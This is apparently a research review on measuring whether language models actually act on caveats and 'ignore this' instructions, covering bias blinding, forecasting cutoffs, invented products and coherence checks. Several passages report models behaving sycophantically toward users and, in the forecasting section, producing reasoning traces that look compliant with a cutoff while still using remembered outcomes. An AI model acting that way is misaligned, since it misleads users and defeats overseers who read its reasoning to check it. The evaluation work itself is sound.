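Subtracting a paraphrase's effect from a caveat's makes most sense if the effects of edits are additive. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) offers some evidence that they are. It uses a fixed list of prompts, each with a fixed response, and records the log-probability that a model gives to each response. These log-probabilities are the model's coordinates on a map. Once each model's mean is subtracted from its coordinates, half the average squared difference between two models' coordinates approximates the KL divergence between them. Editing all the prompts gives the same model new coordinates, and the difference between the new and old coordinates is the prompt shift.

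One study tested 552 open-weight models by appending "Let's think step by step", repeating the prompt, or doing both. The shift from doing both was close to the sum of the separate shifts, with a median error of 6.2%. This percentage makes the error look smaller than it is relative to the shift, because the study divides the error by a length that also includes the model's distance from the average model. The study tested only these two edits, neither of which is a caveat or a paraphrase. To map a caveat's effect, a tester would have to use bare answers as the fixed responses, so that echoing the caveat doesn't count as a shift.

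### Paraphrases that change the meaning

One objection to the paraphrase baseline is that no paraphrase keeps the meaning exactly, so some of the variation it measures is a proper response to meaning rather than noise. In a patient's description, for example, "fairly intense" may suggest slightly more pain than "somewhat intense", and a good doctor might respond to the difference.

Yang, Levy and colleagues accept that paraphrases may change the meaning a little, but reply that this makes their tests conservative, because it raises the baseline and an effect that still exceeds it is more convincing. That reasoning holds for anyone who wants to show that an effect exists. But people who test caveats often want to show that a model merely echoes them, and an inflated baseline biases the test towards that conclusion, because a caveat that works modestly well would look like one that does nothing.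 Testers can reduce this bias by having people check the paraphrases, or by rewording only the parts of the prompt that don't bear on the answer.

Even with perfect paraphrases, a shift that doesn't exceed the baseline doesn't show that there is no effect. The test may have too few questions. MedPerturb, for example, has only 100 descriptions, and the 8B model answered yes to the question about resources for 99 of them, which left almost no room for flips.

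An unsigned measure can also hide an effect. Yang, Levy and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decisions about people whose age, race and gender vary. In Llama-3.1-70B, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic contrasts was significant against matched paraphrases, but those tests compared only the size of the shifts, not their direction. If paraphrases moved some answers up by two units and others down by two, they would produce larger shifts than a change of race that moved every answer up by one, even though only the change of race would favour one race over the other.

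A signed test would have been more informative there, but it also needs a paraphrase baseline. When Yang, Levy and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, each of 28 sets of paraphrases significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment. Rewording can shift answers consistently in one direction, perhaps because the paraphrasing model has its own style.

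To support the claim that a model only echoes a caveat, the tester needs a confidence interval for the shift, not just a p-value above 0.05. An interval from −0.35 to +0.10 is good evidence that the model largely ignores the caveat, because it includes zero and excludes any shift larger than a fifth of the warranted −1.79. An interval from −2.0 to +0.3 includes both zero and the full warranted shift, so the model could be ignoring the caveat or following it perfectly.

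## Instructions to ignore or not to know something

With most caveats, the tester has to work out what the answer should become. Instructions to ignore something allow a more precise test, because the tester can often run the model without that information and compare the answers. This works even for questions with no correct answer, such as whether to hire someone.

The result is easiest to read as a share of a gap. Let K be the model's answer when it has the information, I its answer when it has both the information and an instruction to ignore it, and R its answer in the reference condition. Then

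share of the gap closed = (I − K)/(R − K).

For the late shipment, K is 0.79 and R is 0.30, a gap of 0.49. If "Ignore the tracking report" lowers the answer to 0.55, the instruction has closed 0.24 of that gap, or about half. A model that only echoes the instruction closes none of it, and a negative share means the answer moved away from R.

When the information is in the prompt, the tester can delete it. But what a model learned in training stays in its parameters whatever the prompt contains, so researchers instead ask about things it can't have learned, such as events after its training or products they made up.

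### Deleting race and gender

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) started from DiscrimEval, the benchmark of decisions about people that Yang, Levy and colleagues reanalysed. They kept 65 of its 70 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. One of the five they dropped was about whether to suspend someone's account, where "yes" is bad for the person. Combining each scenario with two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. For the reference condition, they wrote 65 blinded prompts that mention neither race nor gender and call the person "they".

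They then measured the absolute difference in log-odds of "yes" between each of the 520 answers and the blinded answer to the same scenario.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Think only about a redacted copy | 3.81 | 7.25 |

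Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and the instruction that asked most directly for the blinded answer moved them furthest. In the last row, the conversation contained the full scenario followed by a correctly redacted version, and the user told the model to imagine it had never seen the full version. Even with the redacted version available, GPT-4.1's answers were nearly twice as far from its blinded answers as with no instruction.

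The same instructions partly reduced group bias. Christian and Mazor measured this with a regression that predicts each answer from the blinded answer and the person's race and gender. Without an instruction, race and gender significantly improved the prediction in both models. The first three instructions reduced these effects overall, but both models' answers still favoured Black people, and Qwen's bias towards women grew slightly under two of the instructions. With the redacted copy, neither race nor gender had a significant effect in either model.

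### Less bias, larger distance

The two results are compatible because bias is a difference between groups, while the distance also includes any shift that all the groups share. Here is an invented loan decision, in log-odds of "yes".

| Prompt | Woman | Man | Gap between them | Average distance from blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction | +0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
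| "If you didn't know" | +4.5 | +4.0 | 0.5 | 5.25 |

The instruction removes three quarters of the bias, and the model now treats the two applicants almost alike. But the probability of approval rises to about 0.98 for everybody, compared with 0.27 when the prompt doesn't identify the applicant (the blinded value).

Qwen behaved somewhat like this, with its average answer shifting toward "yes" under all three short instructions, most strongly when it had to say what it would have decided without knowing. For GPT-4.1, Christian and Mazor report a significant shift only under "ignore", so the distance of 9.24 probably comes from answers that moved up in some scenarios and down in others.

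Biases in opposite directions can also cancel when a regression averages across scenarios. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 without an instruction, and disfavoured them by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing their gender. If another scenario shifts the opposite way, the average bias looks small even though gender affects the decision more than before in both scenarios.

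The regression is therefore the better measure for someone who wants equal treatment on average, and the distance is better for someone who wants the model to decide as it would without the information. But the distances in the table can make the practical damage look larger than it is, because a move from log-odds of 5 to 14 counts as 9 units even though it hardly changes the probability.

The word "they" in the blinded prompts may also have contributed. It can suggest a non-binary person or more than one person, so blinding does slightly more than remove race and gender. But this is a poor explanation for the rise from 3.85 to 9.24, because every row uses the same blinded answers.

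The instruction itself is a better candidate. Asking "What would your decision have been if you didn't know" instead of "please answer yes or no" might change the answers even when there is nothing to ignore. For Qwen, the researchers also supplied a different start to the reply when they changed the instruction. A tester could separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the race and gender information by adding the instruction to the blinded prompts, which is the missing cell of the two-by-two design. Whatever the result, a user who asked for the blinded decision would still not have received it. But the result would matter for the claim that models can't simulate their own ignorance, since a model might discount race and gender perfectly and still react to the odd phrasing.

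### Asking a blinded copy

Unlike a person, a model can consult a copy of itself that hasn't been given the applicant's race. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. The copy receives only that prompt, not the rest of the conversation, so it can't use anything the first model leaves out.

The models used the tool only some of the time. GPT-4.1 called it in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them, but never when told not to discriminate. None of its redacted prompts contained an explicit mention of race or gender, but a third of those written under the "ignore" instruction still contained a gendered pronoun. Qwen left such pronouns in most of its redacted prompts. Sometimes a model left out the question.

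To test the idea without these mistakes, the researchers supplied correctly redacted calls and the copy's "yes" or "no". Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their answers were closer to the blinded answers than they had been with no instruction, and the group effects were no longer significant. This is more a way to run the reference condition in everyday use than a case of the models ignoring information themselves. A company that already knows which facts its model should ignore can delete them and skip the first model.

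The same remedy worked less well against sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. In a test of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, the prompts gave both sides in full and varied only which side was the user's. Changing the user's side shifted GPT-4.1's preference by 9.34 units of log-odds and Qwen's by 16.10. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic reversed the bias, to 5.94 units against the user.

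A blinded copy of GPT-4.1 judged the dispute with the parties given labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 then accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time if it favoured the user and 76% if it didn't. Christian and Mazor take this to mean that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The models did defer selectively, but these figures don't show that they did so knowingly. A model that averages the copy's verdict with its own biased leaning would also overrule the copy more often when the verdict goes against the user.

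### Events after the end of training

Researchers would like to test a model's forecasting on past events, since the outcomes are already known. The model may have read those outcomes during training, so researchers often add an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether this makes a model forecast as though it didn't know the outcomes.

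The study used about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and nine models whose training data end at various dates from April 2024 to January 2025. About 200 questions had resolved before the earliest of those dates, so every model could have learned the answers. About 276 others resolved after the latest date, so no model could have learned them. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

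Without the instruction, the average Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.11 on the earlier questions and about 0.24 on the later ones, close to the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would score. The instruction made the forecasts for past events worse, as it should, but it closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions, leaving a difference of about 0.07.

The share was 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress because these events appear often in the training data. That fits the pattern, but they didn't measure how often any event appears.

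Some breaches were obvious, but most were not. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications. In a less obvious case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire by January 2024 a probability of 4%, after using past wars to set a rough starting point of 10% to 20%. It may have lowered the forecast because it knew the outcome or because of the details of the war, and its reasoning doesn't show which.

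Li and colleagues distrust reading a model's reasoning to check whether it has followed the cutoff instruction. They asked GPT-4o to flag any reference to later events in the chains of thought, and human annotators agreed with it in 94% of a sample of 36. Under the cutoff instruction, GPT-4o flagged nothing in 98.8% of the traces from models trained to reason and 98.2% of those from other models. Yet the remaining gap was larger for the reasoning models, at 0.097 compared with 0.067. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, the gap was 0.086 for the reasoning models and 0.064 for the others.

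The difference in how clean the traces looked is too small to support a strong conclusion, and the study included only three reasoning models. Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning teaches models to write reasoning that looks compliant but still arrives at the remembered answer. That may be true, but a model that remembers more outcomes also has more to suppress, and the study doesn't report how many outcomes each model knew. It is safer to conclude only that nearly all the traces looked clean while a substantial gap remained.

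### Harder questions or leaked answers

The later questions might be harder. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers test trading systems on past data, notes that market conditions also change, so a fall in performance after the cutoff isn't enough on its own to show memorisation.

Another problem in this study is that the instruction fixes the date at January 2023. A model that obeyed it perfectly would have to forecast at most about 16 months ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones, which could still leave a gap between the two sets.

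The best reply to both worries is to compare two models on the same questions. GPT-5.1's training data run to September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's run to about the end of 2024. Questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 fall after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek's. On these questions, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136 (lower is better). On questions whose answers neither model could know, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 compared with 0.21), so its lead on the earlier questions isn't just due to better forecasting. Each model's score also got worse abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

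Two models can still differ in many ways, and DeepSeek may have benefited more from knowing the general news of late 2024 than from knowing the outcomes. But the instruction also forbade using that news, so using it would also violate the instruction.

Li and colleagues' other check is only weak evidence that the two sets of questions were equally difficult. Metaculus users' forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Both scores are close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, so the early forecasts were barely better than chance and can't show much about which questions were harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead uses the crowd's forecast to measure each question's difficulty, so that the analysis can adjust for it question by question.

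Cutoff dates are also approximate. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, drops any question that opened before a model's stated cutoff, because early reports that bear on the outcome may be in the training data. If the training data included such reports for some of Li and colleagues' later questions, the models knew more than the reference condition requires, and the true gap is larger than the reported one.

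### Products that don't exist

Companies use language models to imitate survey respondents, some of whom should never have heard of the product in question. Their ratings have no correct answer to be compared with, so Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, paired each real item with an invented one that has a similar name. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". A simulated person who knows neither should give both about the same rating.

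The study covers 178 obscure items in six areas, from food additives to civic organisations. The documented facts are favourable for 88 of them and unfavourable for 90. Five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families played people with little knowledge of the subject and rated items from 1 to 7. In the main condition, the prompt also stated that the person had never heard of the item.

In a separate check, the researchers asked two of the models, while they were in character, whether they knew 24 of the real items. Neither said it did in any of its 96 answers. In the ratings, though, favourable real items scored 0.32 points higher than their twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 across the five models, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins.

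A model that merely repeated its prompt would produce the same denials, because the prompt contains the answer. Claims of recognition are no more reliable. While screening the twins, Lee and colleagues had to discard 697 of 1,158 candidates because at least one model claimed to recognise a newly generated name.

The instruction mostly worked. In a condition without the sentence about never having heard of the item, simulated people with little knowledge gave the favourable real items an average of 3.89 and the twins 3.37, whereas a simulated expert gave the real items 5.51. The people who weren't supposed to know anything therefore still rated the real items above the twins, by about a quarter of the margin between the expert's rating and the twins' rating. That difference may be tolerable in a role-play, but it may ruin a survey that compares two products half a point apart.

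### Familiarity and content

Unfavourable items showed no clear leak on average because two opposite effects largely cancelled out. Overall, they scored 0.08 above their twins, with an interval that includes zero. For household chemicals and food additives, where the question asked about safety, the real items scored 0.36 below their twins. For companies and organisations, where the question was less direct, such as how likely the person is to buy from a company, they scored 0.44 above.

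Lee and colleagues explain this with two components. A real name may seem familiar, which raises the rating whatever the facts are, and the model may also use the facts, which raise it for favourable items and lower it for unfavourable ones. Let d₊ be the real item's rating minus the twin's for favourable items, and d₋ the same for unfavourable items. If familiarity adds the same amount to both, and if good and bad facts have equally strong effects, then

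familiarity F = (d₊ + d₋)/2

content S = (d₊ − d₋)/2.

For household chemicals, d₊ is 0.285 and d₋ is −0.565. The familiarity component is half their sum, or −0.140, and the content component is half of d₊ − d₋, or 0.425.

| Area | d₊ | d₋ | Familiarity F | Content S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |

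The model's knowledge of which chemicals are dangerous still seems to affect its ratings of them. With brands, it is mostly knowing that the company exists that affects the ratings, so even a company with a bad record gets better ratings than a name no company uses.

The negative F for chemicals casts doubt on the assumptions, because it would mean that familiarity makes a product seem less safe. The same two contrasts would result if familiarity added 0.10, good facts added 0.185 and bad facts subtracted 0.665, and a hazard may well count for more than a clean record. The opposite signs of d₋ don't depend on these assumptions. But the researchers grouped the areas by type of question only after seeing that the average was near zero, and the areas also differ in their items, so the wording of the question may not explain the opposite signs.

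The twins are the weak point of the method. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk can still guess from the word "husk" that it comes from a plant, whereas "humb" gives no clue. Part of the 0.32 may therefore reflect reasonable inferences that an ignorant human would also make. The invented names clearly carry information too, because twins of favourable items scored 0.79 points above twins of unfavourable ones when the models rated them without playing anyone. Pairing each item with its own twin cancels the cues that the two names share, but not those that only the real name has. The screening also matched token counts less closely than planned.

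Testing people who really don't know the items would show how much of the gap comes from fair guessing, and Lee and colleagues say their study needs this comparison. Using several independent twins per item would also help, because one unlucky string can distort a pair.

### Where a stated cutoff works

Instructions not to know something work best on direct questions. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models that their memory ended in a given year. On questions whose answer had changed since then, such as who is president of the United States, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time.

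The success rate was about 70% on definitions of words that had acquired a new meaning. But a reply counts as a success if it is any closer to the old meaning than the reply without the instruction, so purely random changes would succeed about half the time.

The rate dropped to 19.2% when the question didn't mention the event the model was told to forget. For example, a model told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after that date. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to identify for itself that the 2021 date depends on it.

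The 19.2% is probably too low. A success required the answer to change, so a model that already gave the older answer without the instruction could not count as a success. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, kept only the questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. With the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer to 57% of the remaining indirect questions, compared with 14% in the earlier study. On the direct questions, its rate was lower than in the earlier study, at 65% compared with 86%. The success rate of a caveat evidently depends a good deal on which questions the tester includes.

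Asai and colleagues also improved the prompt. Before answering, the model had to restate the cutoff in one short sentence, then recall a relevant fact from before the cutoff, with its date. On the indirect questions, the share of correct answers rose from 50.5% to 66.4% in GPT-4o and from 39.0% to 58.6% in Llama-3.3-70B. Restating the cutoff alone produced most of the gain (64.6% and 53.2%). The model generates its answer from everything written so far, including its own restatement, so restating a caveat can improve the answer, as it seems to have done here.

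They also asked whether each of 900 wars, battles and other events had ever occurred, identifying each by name and setting a cutoff up to nine years before it. Llama's success rate rose from 72.0% to 89.5% with both steps. This result is less convincing because the right answer under the cutoff is always "no", so a prompt that made the model deny everything would score 100%. Detecting that would require also asking about events from before the cutoff, for which the answer should stay "yes".

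The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Adding "Let's think step by step" halved GPT-4o's success on the indirect questions, from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the forbidden events. But in Gao and colleagues' experiment, models trained to reason did far better than the others. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 71% and o3 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3.

That also seems at odds with the reasoning models' larger gaps in the forecasting study, but a difference between the tasks may explain it. A model can work out that someone in 2018 would have said "2020", because the Olympics come every four years. Ceasefires follow no such rule, so the model has to estimate a probability without letting the outcome influence it. Reasoning may help a model reconstruct an answer that people at the time would have given, but do little to correct a judgement that its knowledge has already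 influenced.

### The same economy in 2030

A tester can also hide the period from the model and keep everything else the same. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three open-weight models the current US interest rate, growth and inflation and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt gave the true date, and the other gave the same figures but claimed that it was February 2030. Both prompts told the model not to use any knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the true date, so a model that obeyed should respond to both in the same way.

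They did this for 80 quarters from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version, and compared the distributions with a permutation test. All three models failed for all three variables, most visibly around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures of November 2008 (growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7%, an interest rate of 1%), the models predicted lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the true date than under the false date in 2030. Their answers usually treated the figures as the start of a recession under the true date, and expressed more concern about inflation under the false one.

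DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for 2008 often cited only the figures in the prompt, and they made good sense. The only reason to doubt them was that the model drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures when forecasting for 2030.

The year 2030 might also change a model's forecasts for reasons unrelated to the knowledge it was told to ignore. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the cutoff to August 2025, which left the models almost nothing to ignore, and varying the date up to 2035. The forecasts changed, and Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but the changes were mostly much smaller than those between true and false dates.

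The models may also have misread the instruction and treated the forecast date as the cutoff. They failed again in a second version where the two dates were the same, which rules out that explanation. In this version the models were allowed to use information about what led up to the forecast, so a mismatch doesn't prove that they broke the instruction. Some replies did prove it, such as a Qwen3 forecast dated August 2008 that mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

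### Ignorance and a good imitation of it

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that even if an instruction had closed the whole gap in the forecasting study, this would not show that the models had stopped using what they knew. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether quarterly economic growth had exceeded 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after, compared with 40% of the few quarters after its training data ended, so the instruction failed. But if the score had fallen to 40%, they point out, the model might only have been imitating a less accurate forecaster.

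This objection is strong against average scores, because a model that has learned every outcome can produce any Brier score by adding errors to its forecasts. It is weaker against a comparison of individual answers, because a model imitating ignorance would have to make the same errors on the same questions as a model that lacks the information. The tester can make that comparison for race and gender, since the blinded prompt contains the same scenario without them, but not for events in the training data, since there is no copy of the model trained without those events.

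*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* defines the ideal comparison as one with an otherwise identical model trained without the later data. Eliseev and Seleznev note that training a series of such models is expensive, and that researchers have done it only with models several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. The nearest substitutes are models trained from scratch on old text. The largest described in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1930.

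Talkie can't leak knowledge of the Second World War, but it is also a much weaker model. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, its two versions scored 20 and 23, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 scored 98 and 94. If a modern model told to pretend that it is 1930 answers differently from Talkie, it may be drawing on knowledge of later events, or it may only be better at answering questions.

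## Checking whether the change carries over to other questions

Suppose that adding the 60% figure lowers a model's probability of "late" from 0.79 to 0.39, exactly the warranted shift, and that rewording the prompt hardly changes the new probability. The model may still have adjusted only its answer to that one question. If its recommendations for the shop's refund budget and replacement orders are the same as before, the caveat has produced only local compliance, meaning that the model answers the question closest to the caveat correctly but answers the others as if the caveat weren't there.

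To find out, the tester asks other questions whose answers depend on whether the shipment is late. Suppose the prompt also states that a customer complains with probability 0.60 if a shipment is late and 0.10 if it is on time, and that the shop refunds $20 for each late order. The table shows the correct answers with each figure and the answers of a model that complies only locally.

| Question | 90% figure | 60% figure, correct | 60% figure, local compliance |
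|---|---|---|---|
| Is it late? | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Is it on time? | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Will the customer complain? | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Would the customer complain if it were late? | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected refunds on 100 such orders | $1,590 | $780 | $1,590 |
| Take a bet that wins $1 if it is late and loses $1 if it isn't? | yes | no | yes |

With the 60% figure, the correct probability of a complaint is 0.39 × 0.60 + 0.61 × 0.10, or about 0.30. The locally compliant model answers 0.50, which would be correct only if the probability of "late" were (0.50 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 0.80, so its answer still depends on the old estimate. The fourth question is a control, because the accuracy of the tracking service doesn't affect how customers react to a late delivery. If that answer falls too, the caveat has probably made the model lower its estimates in general.

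Copying helps with some follow-up questions more than others. In rising order of strength, a tester can use:

- Reworded questions, such as whether the shipment is on time. A model can answer these by restating its first answer or subtracting it from 1.
- Implied questions, such as whether the customer will complain, which mention neither the service nor its accuracy.
- Estimates several steps away, such as how many people the shop needs on its complaints line. The model has to work out for itself that late shipments matter here.
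- Choices with consequences, such as whether to pay for a replacement.
- Challenge by the user, who disputes the answer or brings new evidence.
- Internal read-outs, which look in the activations for signs of what the model treats as true.

The order is only a rough guide. A model can do badly on a bet because it mishandles payoffs, and it can keep its answer when challenged because it never reconsiders anything.

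The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. This adds noise when the model reasons before answering. Smolin and Wilder sampled several chains of thought for each case and several stated probabilities after each chain. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between chains. The tester therefore has to average over many chains before comparing answers from separate conversations.

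### Probabilities that should move together

Coherence checks compare a model's answers with one another, so they work even when nobody knows the correct answer. The simplest is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. A stronger one is the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z), summed over the possible states z.

Here X is a complaint, and z is whether the shipment is late or on time. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measures violations as the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the sum on the right. For the locally compliant model, this residual is ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.30/0.70), or about 0.85.

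Whether a residual of 0.85 is large depends on how incoherent the model is without a caveat. Potash asked seven recent models for the parts of the formula in separate calls. The models had to infer z from records in the prompt, such as a news source's past accuracy or an inspection log. The average size of the residual ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.12. On artificial problems that stated every probability, as the shipment example does, no model averaged more than 0.055. But where the records were verbal and the target combined several linked claims, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80. A residual of 0.85 would therefore clearly indicate local compliance on a problem that states every probability, but would be nearly normal for Haiku on one with verbal records and linked claims.

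Some incoherence comes only from sensitivity to wording. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and separated the part of the residual that changed with the wording from the part that persisted. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average residual, 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's interval included zero. (The persistent part is a root-mean-square, so it can exceed the average.) Averaging over wordings would therefore reduce GLM's residual much more than Gemini's. A tester can also subtract the residual without the caveat from the residual with it, which removes any incoherence present in both cases.

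The simple check on an event and its opposite is less useful with these models because they nearly always pass it. Smaller models can fail it on subjects they know little about. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that is 60% confident that a man was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. They attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that stating a claim in the prompt can raise the model's confidence in it. To correct for this, they divide each confidence by the total over the competing claims, here 120%, which gives 50% for each year. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's average total was higher when its answer was wrong. Asking only "Is the shipment late?" risks the same bias, so a tester should also ask whether it is on time.

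A model can be coherent and still be wrong. For example, a model that ignored the caveat entirely would pass a coherence check. In every model Potash tested, larger residuals went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), so a large residual is a good warning, but a small one doesn't show that the model is right. Checking claims in pairs can also miss incoherence across the full set, because every pair can pass even when no single joint distribution fits all the answers (*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, 2026).

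### An instruction that reaches the next word

An instruction can change a model's predictions in sentences that don't restate the instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another, then measured how it would complete a sentence. For example, if "letter" means "mouse", then "letter" should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%.

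Mentioning a word in a prompt makes it more likely to reappear. This could explain some of the rise, but it can't explain most of it, because the same instruction produced no such reversal in sentences where it didn't apply, such as one about posting a letter.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the incomplete sentence. The inserted sentence could reverse the completions when it followed the instruction, but such sentences barely changed the completions when there was no instruction.

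| Instruction | Sentence that follows | What happens to the instructed completion |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Hardly changes |
| "mouse" means "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Becomes less likely, without a reversal |
| "letter" means "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Loses to the ordinary word |
| "mouse" means "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Loses to the ordinary word |

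In the third row, the inserted sentence only uses "mouse" in its normal sense. Caveats may stop working just as easily. A warning about the tracking service could work when the question comes right after it, but fail once the prompt includes an email in which a colleague relies on the service as usual. So testers should fill the space between the caveat and the question with the kind of text users will have there.

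The study tested one model, which answered without reasoning. The instruction was about how to interpret a word, but the test measured which word the model produced. One alternative wording told the model, "Do not change how you produce these words", and the pattern was qualitatively the same, even though the warranted shift under that wording is arguably zero. Some of the shift may come from the model overapplying the instruction, and a test that looked only for a large shift would count that as success.

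### Personality prompts and behaviour

Choices are a harder test than completions. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompts that described them as agreeable or self-regulated. The models then filled in two standard questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-regulation.

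To measure behaviour, Han and colleagues tested the agreeable persona for sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a conflicting opinion from the user, and was scored on whether it switched its answer. They tested the self-regulated persona with a card game used to study risk-taking in people. The player chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing points for bad ones.

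Han and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether its prompt contained the persona. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds that the persona was present when a score rises by one standard deviation. The ranges cover three ways of writing the persona.

| Persona | Coefficient for the matching questionnaire trait | Coefficient for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
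| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

A coefficient of 3.6 multiplies the odds by about 37, and one of 0.32 multiplies them by about 1.4. The questionnaire answers are almost enough to identify the persona, while the behaviour hardly helps. None of the coefficients for risk-taking was significant, but the one for sycophancy was significant under at least one way of writing the persona.

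Copying would produce the questionnaire result, because the researchers built the personas from trait keywords and the questionnaires ask about those same traits. The behavioural result is harder to interpret because nobody knows how much the persona should change the model's behaviour. Studies of people suggest that agreeable people conform more, but they don't establish how often a model told to be agreeable should change its mind about a moral dilemma. A small effect could mean that the model failed to act on the persona or that it interpreted the persona reasonably.

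The gap between questionnaires and behaviour also appeared without personas. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, which is about what chance would give. Larger models did somewhat better, with Qwen3-235B matching the human direction 82% of the time. The study included no reasoning models.

More recent models can act much more consistently with what they report, at least when the choice follows directly from a probability. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. A bet that gains r points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the event's probability exceeds 1/(r + 1). GPT-5.6 Terra switched its choice close to the right threshold in all three forms. Weaker models switched at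 different points depending on the form, and often needed a higher probability before they would bet.

We can also use the formula to choose a bet for a caveat test. With r = 2, the threshold is 0.33, so a model should accept the bet at both 0.79 and 0.39, and its choice doesn't show whether the caveat had an effect. With r = 1, the threshold is 0.50, so the model should accept at 0.79 and decline at 0.39.

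A model's stated positions can change more or less often than its choices. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral and safety questions, then asked for their positions again and had them choose between software tools that implied one position or the other. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its choices, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated positions and 40.0% of its choices. Like flip rates, these percentages depend partly on how close each answer was to changing.

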